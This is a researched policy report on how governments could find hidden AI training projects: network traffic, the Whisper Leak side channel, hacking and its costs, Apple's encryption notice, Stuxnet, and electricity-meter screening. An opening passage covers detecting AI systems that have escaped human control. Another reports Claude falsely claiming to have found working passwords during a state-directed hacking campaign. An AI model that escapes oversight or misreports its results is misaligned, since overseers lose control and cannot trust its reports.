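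Use of AI services is visible in a similar way, because a program that connects to a website normally sends the site's name unencrypted. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. The experts were most confident in monitoring traffic to the companies that run large models, because an escaped system that relies on a frontier model has to contact one of a few providers for each step of its reasoning. Bollinger and colleagues rated the method's feasibility as medium and its value as high, but did not test it. They warn that less is visible from outside as AI systems move from the cloud to local machines.

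The same traffic from a hidden human project would show only that the team uses somebody else's model. That could matter if the team were distilling the model, but the volume of traffic would be too small to reveal this. The text of 300,000 answers, at about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each and 4 bytes per token, is only 1.2 gigabytes.

### Recognising a topic without reading it

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, showed that encrypted chatbot traffic can sometimes reveal the topic of a user's question. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. TLS hides the token but adds only a small fixed amount to its length, so anyone watching the connection can see the sizes of the encrypted messages and the pauses between them. Earlier researchers had used the sizes to reconstruct plausible versions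 of a chatbot's answers.

The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the encrypted replies on cloud machines and trained three kinds of classifier on the replies' sizes and timings. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, to check that the classifiers had learned more than particular wordings.

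The scale used to score the classifiers rewards both finding the target conversations and avoiding false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about half that. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Amazon's models were the most resistant, at 71% and 78%, and Google's scored 82% to 84%. For most models, the sizes mattered much more than the timings.

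Conversations on the target topic would be far rarer in the traffic an agency monitors than in a test where they make up nearly half. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. They calculated that, for the same 17 models, a classifier set to catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations would raise no false alarms. When it had to catch half, only eight models still had no false alarms. For most of the others, at least nine in ten alarms would be false.

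The claim of no false alarms rests on a test with at most 11,716 ordinary questions, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate that would matter in practice. Suppose the classifier screened a million ordinary conversations and 100 on the target topic, and caught 10 of those 100. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 100,000, it would also raise 10 false alarms, so half its alarms would be wrong. At that rate, a test of this size would usually show no false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating and advise a conservative reading. They also expect that an attacker with more data, or with several conversations from the same person, would do better than they did.

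Questions about training AI models would also be harder to pick out than questions about money laundering, because the answers probably resemble answers to other programming questions, which millions of programmers ask chatbots every day. An agency could still use such a classifier on a short list of people it already suspected, if it could lawfully watch their connections.

After McDonald and Bar Or warned them in June 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft also began to close the leak by adding random amounts of text to each piece of an answer. For one model, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, which McDonald and Bar Or thought was probably enough to end the practical risk for now. Sending tokens in groups of five or more also removed most of the risk for most models, but not for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

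### How much data a training run moves

Whisper Leak is about the traffic of people using a model. Training a model leaves a different trace, and the size of that trace depends mostly on whether the chips are in one place.

Project D, the researcher with eight GPUs of her own, has to download her training data before she disconnects from the internet. A trillion tokens at about 4 bytes each come to 4 terabytes (TB), which takes about 18 hours to download at 500 megabits per second. That is enough data to train a model with 10 billion parameters, or weights. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run needs about 6 × 10²² operations. Eight H100s would need three months at full speed and closer to half a year in practice. During that time, no data would cross her internet connection.

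Suppose the volunteers in Project C train the same model across their own machines. At 4 bytes per parameter, each full exchange of results moves 40 GB per participant. Exchanging results at each of 10,000 steps would move 400 TB per participant, while exchanging them only every hundredth step would move 4 TB. The averages below are for a 100-day run.

| Project | Data moved over one connection | Average rate | What an observer would see |
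|---|---|---|---|
| D, loading its data | 4 TB | 500 megabits per second for 18 hours | one large download, then nothing |
| C, exchanging at every step | 400 TB per participant | 370 megabits per second for 100 days | heavy traffic day and night |
| C, exchanging at every hundredth step | 4 TB per participant | 3.7 megabits per second | 40 GB about once a day |

The total alone would not let an agency tell D from the version of C that uses less data, since both move 4 TB. The timing and direction of the traffic are more useful. D downloads its data once, from a public website or a storage company. Each of C's volunteers sends and receives about the same amount every day, mostly to and from the same few machines in other countries. A nightly backup also sends a regular burst of data, but to one company's servers. File-sharing networks connect homes in many countries, but the connections keep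 changing. If C's members passed their results through rented cloud storage, each would seem to be exchanging data only with the cloud company, and that company's records would be more useful than traffic intercepted from the cable.

Real projects already use the method that exchanges less data. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained with partners on three continents in late 2024, also had 10 billion parameters and used a trillion tokens. Its machines exchanged results every hundred steps and sent 1 byte per parameter instead of 4. In the example above, that would cut each participant's daily exchange to 10 GB, about as much as an hour and a half of ultra-high-definition film.

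INTELLECT-1 is no longer the largest model trained over the internet. The largest later run with a published description appears to be Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, according to its makers' March 2026 paper. At 4 bytes per parameter, a full exchange would move 288 GB, but its makers compressed the exchanges heavily. Such methods reduce traffic by exchanging data less often and less precisely, so a larger model need not produce more traffic than a smaller one.

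Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to break an agreement on AI would use highly distributed training, and that sites of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Such sites would generate heavy traffic if they exchanged results often, and two buildings that exchange hundreds of terabytes are easier to notice than a group of homes that exchange 10 GB a day. Traffic analysis is therefore better at catching larger distributed projects than small ones.

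### Searching traffic without a suspect

An agency could look for these patterns only if it had the traffic records of many people it did not suspect. Section 702 does not permit such collection. Executive Order 12333 allows bulk collection abroad, but Executive Order 14086 limits the use of signals collected in bulk to six purposes, including countering terrorism, spying, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Finding AI projects is not one of the six. The president can add purposes, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

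British law is more permissive. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets GCHQ intercept the communications of people outside the British Islands in bulk, under a warrant that a minister issues and a senior judge approves. GCHQ can examine the content only for purposes listed in the warrant, but it does not have to name a suspect first.

Agencies can also buy traffic records. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden published a letter in which the NSA's director confirmed that the agency buys "netflow" data, including for traffic that stays inside the United States. Each record lists two internet addresses, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. The director said the records helped protect defence contractors from cyberattacks. Records like these might include D's download, although no authority would allow the government to intercept it. But the sellers do not cover every network, and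 they often record only a sample of the traffic. Even a complete record would show only that somebody downloaded 4 TB.

### Orders that get past encryption

Some governments have tried to make companies keep the ability to read encrypted data. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act lets Britain's Home Secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which can require it to change its service so that it can hand over data when the police or an intelligence agency has a warrant. The notice itself does not authorise any search.

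The best-known notice went to Apple in January 2025. By default, Apple holds the keys to most of what its customers store in iCloud, its online storage service, but an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection gives the keys to the customer. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, so it can still read their iCloud backups, photos and notes and give them to investigators who have a valid order, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. Apple's messages and video calls are still end-to-end encrypted in Britain.

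The notice to Apple was secret, so the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance, decided to proceed on assumed facts. As Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* summarised them in August 2025, Apple had to "remove electronic protection where practicable" from the iCloud data of users worldwide. On the same assumptions, investigators could not search in bulk and would need a warrant for particular people, organisations or premises, though one warrant could cover several of them in a single investigation.

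The American government objected. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, and later reports said it covered only British users. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's latest judgment (2026), Apple's first legal challenge ended because circumstances had changed, and Apple began another in July 2026.

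That judgment, of 19 November 2026, forced the government to admit that the notice exists. The Home Office had argued that even confirming it would damage national security. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the judges found this hard to accept because officials had briefed newspapers about the notice with authorisation from above. The government had also allowed Apple to brief senior American officials. The judges pointed out that anyone could find out whether the notice existed by asking Google's chatbot.

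The notice stays in force, and the tribunal has yet to decide how much of its content to publish. A full hearing should follow in the first half of 2027. The judges said they could hear two of Apple's five grounds of challenge entirely in public. One is whether the power extends to interception outside Britain. The other is whether the Home Office can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. The second question could matter for AI, because if the Home Office can stop Apple from offering storage that Apple cannot read, it might be able to make similar demands of a cloud company that rents out GPUs with confidential computing.

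A notice like Apple's would do little to uncover an unknown project, because an investigator would still need a warrant, and therefore a suspect. It might help investigate a known project, for example if a British member of Project C had a phone backup containing discussions with the others. Even then, a British warrant would need a ground such as serious crime or national security, and ordinary AI training is not a crime in Britain either.

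Australia passed a similar law in 2018. Its government can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to use an ability it already has, or order it to build a new one. The law forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness" in a product. Supporters regard that as the main safeguard, while critics doubt that a company can weaken encryption for one customer without weakening it for all. No Australian order to build a new ability is publicly known.

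### Whether encryption leaves agencies blind

The FBI has warned since at least 2014 that it is "going dark", meaning that it can get a warrant for a suspect's messages and still be unable to read them. Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* reports that the British government makes the same case with examples of terrorism and child sexual abuse. The Home Office says it uses its powers only when necessary and under strict safeguards. After the November ruling, a government spokesperson said Apple had been helping the police and intelligence agencies "for several years", according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*.

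Apple answers that any way into encrypted data weakens its products for everyone, because criminals and foreign spies would look for the same way in. Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email, told TechRadar that no backdoor "only lets the good guys in" (*'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*). Both companies sell encryption, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, but the recent history of American telephone companies supports it.

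American officials say that in 2024 Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon targeted nine telecom companies, including Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile. Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* reports that they stole recordings of phone calls and many call records. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had also copied information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign state had therefore obtained data from a system built for lawful wiretaps. In December CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messages.

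In June 2022, two years before the intrusion, a report commissioned by CISA found that hackers could compromise American phone networks from anywhere in the world. CISA withheld the report for four years. The networks may still be exposed. In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecom firms still had equipment and data-centre space in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared in the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*).

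Salt Typhoon shows that a foreign state can obtain customers' calls from a company that has access to them, and that the damage can reach the police's own investigations. End-to-end encryption would have protected the content of the calls but not the call records. The intrusion does not prove that Apple would lose control of a backdoor, because Apple may defend its systems better than the phone companies did, and the hackers may have got in without using the wiretap systems.

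Because of that gap, critics also argue that agencies are not really blind. In 2016 a group of security experts and former officials convened by Harvard's Berkman Center argued that most metadata would stay unencrypted, because companies need it to run their services, and that connected devices would give investigators new sources of information. Agencies can also break into a phone or laptop and read the messages there.

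Encryption does little to hinder an agency that is still looking for a hidden AI project, because the agency doesn't yet know whose messages to read and most of what it could use is metadata anyway. The agencies' complaint about encryption has more force once they have a suspect. Metadata might show that the volunteers in Project C exchange 10 GB every day, and perhaps that they are training a model. Only their messages and files would show what the model is for. If those are end-to-end encrypted, the agency needs a cooperative member or access to one of the volunteers' machines.

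## Breaking into a project's devices and networks

The volunteers in Project C can encrypt every message end to end, but their devices have to decrypt the messages before they can read them, just as an engineer's laptop has to decrypt code before she can edit it. Someone who breaks into the laptop can read whatever she reads, along with notes and training logs that she never sent to anyone. Agencies therefore turn to network exploitation when interception gives them only metadata.

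European police showed how much breaking into devices can yield in 2020, when French investigators got into the phones of EncroChat, an encrypted messaging service popular with drug traffickers. They read messages on the phones themselves, where encryption did not protect them. By 2023, Europol, the European Union's police agency, had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests.

The police did not know most of those people beforehand, so exploitation can sometimes find new suspects. But the EncroChat hack worked because so many of the service's customers were criminals. There is no known service whose customers are mostly hidden AI projects. If an agency broke into a GPU rental company, it would find mostly universities and start-ups.

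An agency usually has to choose a person or machine to target before it can break in. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the RAND Corporation, describes a similar limit on surveillance. A spy might leave a memory card for a colleague inside a discarded paper cup. Mulligan points out that even with AI, a security service can't investigate every piece of litter in a city, but it can investigate every piece that a suspected spy drops.

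### What intruders have taken

The NSA's operation against Huawei is the closest public parallel to an investigation of Project B, the Chinese company with 500 chips. One aim was to find links between Huawei and the Chinese military, Lincoln Daily News reported. The NSA got into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, learned how its large routers and switches worked, and monitored its top executives' communications. ITPro reported in *NSA hacked into Huawei servers, according to reports* that the agency also obtained source code for several products and information on 1,400 customers. IEEE Spectrum reported that the operation began in 2007, while ITPro gave the year as 2009.

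In March 2014, the New York Times and Der Spiegel revealed the operation, using documents from Edward Snowden. Neither reported that the NSA had found the military links it was looking for. Snowden's documents may simply not have covered the result. But even years of access to a company may not settle how close it is to its government, because finding no army contract would prove little, even though finding one would be strong evidence of a link.

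The NSA also targeted Huawei to reach people who used its products. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perloth, 2014) quotes an NSA document: "Many of our targets communicate over Huawei-produced products." A small AI project has no such customers, so an agency would have less reason to spend years on it.

An intruder can learn a good deal about an AI project without reaching the model. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI's executives told the staff and board about the breach in April 2023 but did not inform the police, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's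 internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024). They believed the hacker was a private individual with no government ties, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024).

The breach became public in July 2024, when two people familiar with it told the New York Times. Nobody has said publicly what the hacker wanted. An agency trying to work out what a project is for could learn more from staff discussions like these than from the model's weights, which come with no explanation.

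In May 2024 attackers emailed malicious software to fewer than ten people, all of whom seemed to be directly connected to one leading American AI organisation. The email security company Proofpoint, which made the campaign public in a *Security Brief*, thought the attackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI. It found signs that they spoke Chinese but could not link them to a particular state objective with high confidence. It did not name the organisation or report that anyone had lost data.

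That October OpenAI disclosed that the same group had targeted its staff earlier in the year, according to Fortune (2024). The group had sent emails posing as a ChatGPT user asking for help. OpenAI said its security systems had stopped the emails before they reached employees' work accounts.

### A price list for hacking

On 16 February 2024 someone posted internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on GitHub. The files included marketing documents and thousands of chat messages. The company's clients included the police, the Ministry of State Security and the army, according to SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*. It seems to have broken into at least 14 governments, as well as NATO, universities, and pro-democracy groups in Hong Kong.

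SentinelOne, a security company, had not yet decided whether the leaked i-Soon files were authentic, but a senior analyst at Google's security firm Mandiant told Michigan Public (2024) that he had every reason to believe they were. Two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press (2024) that the company and the Chinese police were investigating the leak. Nobody knows who leaked the files.

Clients periodically sent i-Soon lists of targets, according to Krebs on Security (2024), so at least in this part of the business, somebody in the government had already chosen whom to investigate. But contractors also chose their own targets. In March 2025 the Justice Department (2025) announced charges against eight i-Soon employees, two police officers and two other hackers. It alleged that Chinese contractors often looked for any computer with weak security, broke in, and only then searched for something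 to sell, and that much of what they stole was of no interest to the government. Contractors working this way could find a hidden AI project by chance, but they would be unlikely to recognise it.

The indictment also alleges that i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox, plus a fee for analysing the contents, according to the Justice Department. The leaked files list a price of $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. Many of the hackers earned less than $1,000 a month, according to The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024), so $55,000 would have paid one of them for more than four years. The prices presumably also covered failed attempts, software and profit. An American agency would probably pay more, since its staff cost more and it would take more care to avoid discovery.

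The table applies i-Soon's prices to three groups of targets. The largest, 10,000 people, is within Scher's estimate of how many researchers matter to frontier AI. The last column assumes that one in a hundred break-ins is noticed, a figure chosen only to show how the risk grows.

| Inboxes | Cost at $10,000 each | Cost at $75,000 each | Break-ins noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100,000 | $750,000 | probably none |
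| 1,000 | $10 million | $75 million | about 10 |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $750 million | about 100 |

At these prices, a large agency could easily afford to investigate ten suspects. Searching 10,000 inboxes would be expensive and would almost certainly become public.

### Whether AI makes break-ins cheaper

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude wrongly claimed to have found working passwords and presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to confirm the account.

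Since then the method has spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigates, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Lone criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had taken. Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and it described these cases as its most notable, so they do not show how much skilled labor a typical operation requires.

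Tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, give a more controlled measure. The institute built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in three of ten attempts. But no one was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test therefore did not measure whether a model could get in undetected, as an intelligence agency would need to.

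Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software and search their records for intruders, as Anthropic argued in November 2025. Its investigators had used Claude to analyse the attack. But Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian-linked group whose AI tools rebuilt its malicious software whenever a security product detected it. Microsoft thinks attackers are ahead for now, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*.

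Who gains more probably depends on who repairs the flaws. A large company can have staff fixing them full-time, while a small team mostly waits for updates from its software suppliers. AI might therefore make small teams easier to break into even if it makes large companies harder.

If AI cut the price to $100 an inbox, searching all 10,000 would cost $1 million. AI could also read the stolen messages, which would otherwise take analysts years. Cost would no longer be the obstacle, but about 100 break-ins would still be noticed unless AI also made them harder to detect. Nearly all the inboxes would belong to people with no hidden project, and an American agency could not lawfully search US persons' inboxes this way.

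### State hackers and AI research since 2025

State hackers now seek AI research more often, though there is little public evidence of thefts from AI companies. Google began tracking a Chinese-linked group it calls UNC6508 in early 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America*. Between September 2023 and November 2025, the group looked for information on AI, among other subjects, at American and Canadian research institutions. It stole data for more than a year before anyone detected it, according to iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities*.

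Proofpoint found that another China-aligned group has tried to steal passwords from AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms since at least April 2025.

In February 2026 Google had not seen state groups directly attack frontier models or generative AI products, according to iAfrica. By September Google reported that state hackers and extortion gangs were increasingly seeking companies' AI research and models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). The targets included AI developers as well as hospitals, government bodies and military organisations that use AI. Google sells security services, so it benefits when companies worry about such threats.

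The hacking by the Russian-linked group in Anthropic's report is the closest case to an investigation of a small technology project. The group mainly targeted Ukrainian officials, but it also copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. After several days of work on the kit, the group knew the product's design, its parts and their suppliers, and some details of an unannounced product. An agency would want much the same information about Project B. Anthropic caught the group because it used Claude for the work.

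### What can go wrong

These cases came to light in several ways. Snowden took the Huawei documents from inside the NSA, a security company spotted the emails of May 2024, and an AI provider noticed the Russian-linked group. An agency can control its own methods, but it can't rule out a leak years later by someone who disagrees with the operation.

Discovery of a hacking operation can damage diplomatic relations. News that the NSA had spied on Huawei broke just before President Obama was due to meet President Xi in The Hague, according to Next TV's *NSA Spied On Huawei*. China has also begun to answer American indictments with accusations of its own. In April 2025, police in Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list and accused them of attacking computers used for the Asian Winter Games.

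AI is already a source of tension between the United States and China. In September 2026 the FBI, NSA and CISA accused Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies, as Boston 25 News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Proof that the NSA had broken into a Chinese AI company would probably cause a bigger dispute than these accusations did.

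Break-ins can also hurt people unconnected to the target. The Russian-linked group reached some of its targets by compromising at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which exposed other guests too. The Justice Department said Chinese contractors had left systems around the world open to later attacks by others. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, spread to computers in other countries. The NSA lost control of some of its hacking tools, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable hospital computers across Britain.

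An agency may also break into the wrong target. One i-Soon employee hacked a university that was not on the client's list, and his supervisor dismissed it as an accident. Analysts can misread files even when they come from the right target. A team that builds AI to find and repair software flaws will have code that exploits those flaws, and a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA will keep a list of dangerous sequences. If an analyst mistakes such a project for a weapons program, the government may act against people who are reducing the danger.

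The target can make a similar mistake about the intruder. Someone who finds an intruder's software in a network usually can't tell whether it is there to copy files or to destroy them later. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this the cybersecurity dilemma, because a state that spies only to defend itself can look as if it is preparing an attack. In the Huawei operation, the NSA was both spying and planning to use Huawei's equipment for offensive operations if the president ordered them.

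### Whether it breaks international law

Nearly every country makes foreign spying a crime under its own law, but international law is much less clear. No general treaty forbids peacetime espionage, and copying files is not an armed attack. The dispute is over whether entering a computer in another country without permission violates that country's sovereignty, meaning its exclusive authority over its own territory.

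The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known attempt to settle how international law applies to cyber espionage. A group of legal experts wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre. They concluded that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the method may be, for example if it damages the computers. Most of them also thought that an agent who enters a country to plug in a device violates its sovereignty, but that someone who copies the same data from abroad does not.

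Governments disagree about whether international law forbids breaking into networks in another country. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that it has no rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on coercing another state. The Pentagon's chief lawyer, Paul Ney, argued in 2020 that states cannot have agreed on a prohibition, because many have said nothing about the legality of countless publicly known intrusions.

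France's defence ministry wrote in 2019 that any unauthorised entry into French systems by a state may breach French sovereignty. The African Union went further in 2024, declaring any unauthorised access by one state to another's systems unlawful, even if it causes no damage.

One argument for the stricter view is that almost everyone would call it a violation if foreign agents searched an office in Paris without permission, so it seems odd that they could lawfully search the same office's computers from another country. As for Ney's argument, states may keep quiet because they spy too or don't want to admit what they lost. But his point about practice is hard to dismiss, because states that object to being hacked mostly go on hacking others. China, for example, insists on sovereignty over its own networks while hiring hacking contractors like i-Soon.

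Whether an intrusion breaks international law matters in practice mainly for retaliation. If it does, the victim may respond with measures that would otherwise be illegal. If it doesn't, the victim can still protest, expel diplomats or impose some kinds of sanctions.

In 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. Executive Order 14086 sets the same limit on American agencies. Copying an AI project's files only to judge its danger would therefore violate neither the agreement nor the order.

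### Small targets and large ones

A small team usually has no security staff, and its members may work on personal laptops, so an agency that knows about the team should find it easier to break into than a large AI company. A small team is also less likely to notice an intruder. OpenAI's systems blocked the malicious emails sent to its staff, but large research institutions failed to notice UNC6508 for more than a year, and a group of five volunteers would probably do worse than either.

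Small teams have some advantages against intruders. They often use email and storage from companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose security is far better than anything they could build. They also have fewer people to trick into opening a malicious attachment than a company with thousands of employees.

A project's size matters most before the break-in, when the agency has to learn whose devices to attack. Almost all the addresses in the campaigns that Proofpoint examined seemed to be public, and i-Soon's clients could name the ministries they wanted to target. An agency looking for a small, hidden project starts without such names or addresses, though the project's laptops may be easy to break into.

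### Projects B and C

An agency could learn of Project B from chip sales records or an intercepted message, and could reach B's computers through their ordinary internet connection. Executive Order 12333 would cover the operation. The agency would look for training logs, which show how large the models are, and for contracts and messages that show who wants them. At i-Soon's highest price, the inboxes of ten senior employees would cost $750,000, a small sum for an agency that takes B seriously.

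Discovery would do more harm. If B turned out to be making software for hospitals, the United States would have hacked a harmless company and given Beijing a fair reason to complain. Beijing might also assume that the agency wanted B's techniques, because B could not tell a safety investigation from commercial theft. The 500 chips alone are weak grounds for taking these risks, so the case for breaking in is much stronger if the agency already has some evidence that B works for the military or on something dangerous.

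Project C would be easier to break into, because any one member's files would be enough and an agency could target the foreign member with the weakest security. If the group accepts new volunteers, the agency may not need to break in, since an officer could join under a false name and receive the same files. However, the law restricts how American agencies may secretly take part in organisations inside the United States.

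If the group is closed, the agency has to be sure whose machine it is entering. A member's home computer may belong to an employer or be shared with family. The rules on US persons would protect the American members. Other members may live in allied countries. If a volunteer lived in Lyon, the agency would have to consider France's view of sovereignty. In that case it would do better to ask the French government for help, which would give France a say in whether the project is worth investigating.

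## Finding projects on private or disconnected computers

An agency can break into the machines in Project C because they have to stay online to train a model together. Project D's researcher has already taken her server offline, and Project B could do the same with its 500 chips. When a project runs its work on-premises, meaning on computers it owns and keeps itself, the agency loses sources of information in a fairly predictable order.

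If a project uses no cloud company, investigators have no provider records to obtain. Only the project holds the invoices, logs and power readings, and a legal order for them would tell it about the investigation. If its staff work in the same building as the chips, they send their commands over an internal network, so most of the traffic never reaches outside networks. If the computers are also air-gapped, meaning they have no network connection to the outside world, nobody can access the chips remotely.

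| Where the work runs | What the agency loses | What it may still reach |
|---|---|---|
| the project's own computers, online | provider records and most traffic | email, downloads and remote log-ins; the computers themselves; chip sales and electricity records |
| the project's own computers, behind an air gap | all remote access to the chips | staff phones and email; chip sales and electricity records; people who enter the building |

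An air gap also inconveniences the project, because somebody has to carry data and software in and results out. An intruder's software can travel the same way.

### How intruders reached Natanz

The best-known attack on a disconnected site is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged it, so accounts of it rely on journalists' anonymous sources and on security companies that analyzed the software.

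David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that the operation began in 2006 with a small program that mapped the plant's control computers and sent the map out. The mapping took months, and the attackers needed the map to write software that could damage those particular machines. They then tested the software on centrifuges of the same type as the plant's.

To get Stuxnet across the air gap at Natanz, the attackers relied on engineers and maintenance workers who could walk into the plant. Some were spies, and others didn't know what they were carrying. In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got in by working for a front company after an earlier front company had failed to win access. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that a Dutch engineer had gone in instead, but in both accounts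 a person entered the plant.

Later versions of Stuxnet spread from outside firms. The security company Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organisations in Iran, which other researchers identified as industrial suppliers. Around the end of 2009, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, which many analysts attribute to Stuxnet.

So an air gap can fail, but this operation took years and a lot of money, and its target was known from the start. An Iranian opposition group had revealed Natanz in 2002, and United Nations inspectors had been visiting since 2003. The attackers could find out who supplied the plant and who repaired its equipment.

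An eight-GPU server in an ordinary building offers none of these starting points. It needs little maintenance, and its owner may be the only person who ever touches it. University researchers have made offline computers leak data through fan noise, blinking lights and radio emissions, but this works only if malware is already on the computer and a receiver is nearby, so the agency must already know which room to target.

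### What an electricity meter shows

A disconnected computer still uses electricity. Nvidia's eight-H100 server draws up to about 10 kW, close to the rate of a home car charger. Running at full power all month, it uses about 7,300 kilowatt-hours (kWh), some eight times as much as an average American home. A car driven 1,600 km a month needs about 300 kWh, or 30 hours of charging at 10 kW.

| Load, running all month | Monthly use | Where it would be ordinary |
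|---|---|---|
| 10 kW, one eight-GPU server | about 7,300 kWh | a small shop or office |
| 100 kW, about 100 H100-equivalents | about 73,000 kWh | a mid-size business |
| 500 kW, Project B | about 365,000 kWh | a large office building or small factory |

A house with such a server would therefore stand out on a list of monthly totals, but a commercial building would not. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, millions of commercial customers are large enough to hide a 100 kW load.

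Patterns of electricity use narrow the search somewhat. Most businesses use less electricity at night, whereas chips in constant use draw the same amount day and night. But telephone exchanges, buildings full of refrigerators, cryptocurrency mines and factories that never stop also have flat loads. So do ordinary data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 of them worldwide draw more than 100 kW. A project that runs short experiments and then leaves its chips idle would not have a flat load.

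### The Sacramento search

Police in Sacramento, California, spent about a decade searching the customer electricity records of the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), the publicly owned power company, for illegal indoor cannabis farms. Indoor growers typically light young plants for 18 hours a day and mature plants for 12, so their electricity use follows a recognisable daily pattern.

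The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) describes the procedure. About every three months, the police asked the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) to list the residential customers in each zip code who had used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month. The police removed the addresses outside the city, and SMUD then picked out the customers whose use followed a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle. Those who had used less than 8,000 kWh generally received a warning letter. The police investigated the heavier users and applied for a search warrant if they found enough evidence.

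According to the city, nearly 97% of its investigations into illegal cannabis farms began with this electricity data. This is the best evidence here that such data can reveal unreported sites, but the figure counts investigations rather than farms and partly reflects where the police chose to look.

The method depended on the lighting cycle. D's server would easily have exceeded the 2,800 kWh threshold, but its steady load has no 12-hour or 18-hour cycle, so SMUD would have dropped it from the list. A search for AI would need a filter that picks out flat loads. Nobody has published a test of such a filter on household data.

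The Sacramento police lowered the threshold several times because growers were buying more efficient equipment. The threshold was 7,000 kWh in 2014, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose lawyers represented customers in a lawsuit against the programme. SMUD's analysts acknowledged that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use. *Electronic Frontier Foundation*, a summary of EFF's brief in the newsletter smartmeterscience, reports that one analyst had himself used 3,500 kWh in a month. In July 2023 SMUD sent the police data on more than 10,000 customers. After the police shortened the list, an analyst still had 4,800 locations to check and found a possible pattern at four of them.

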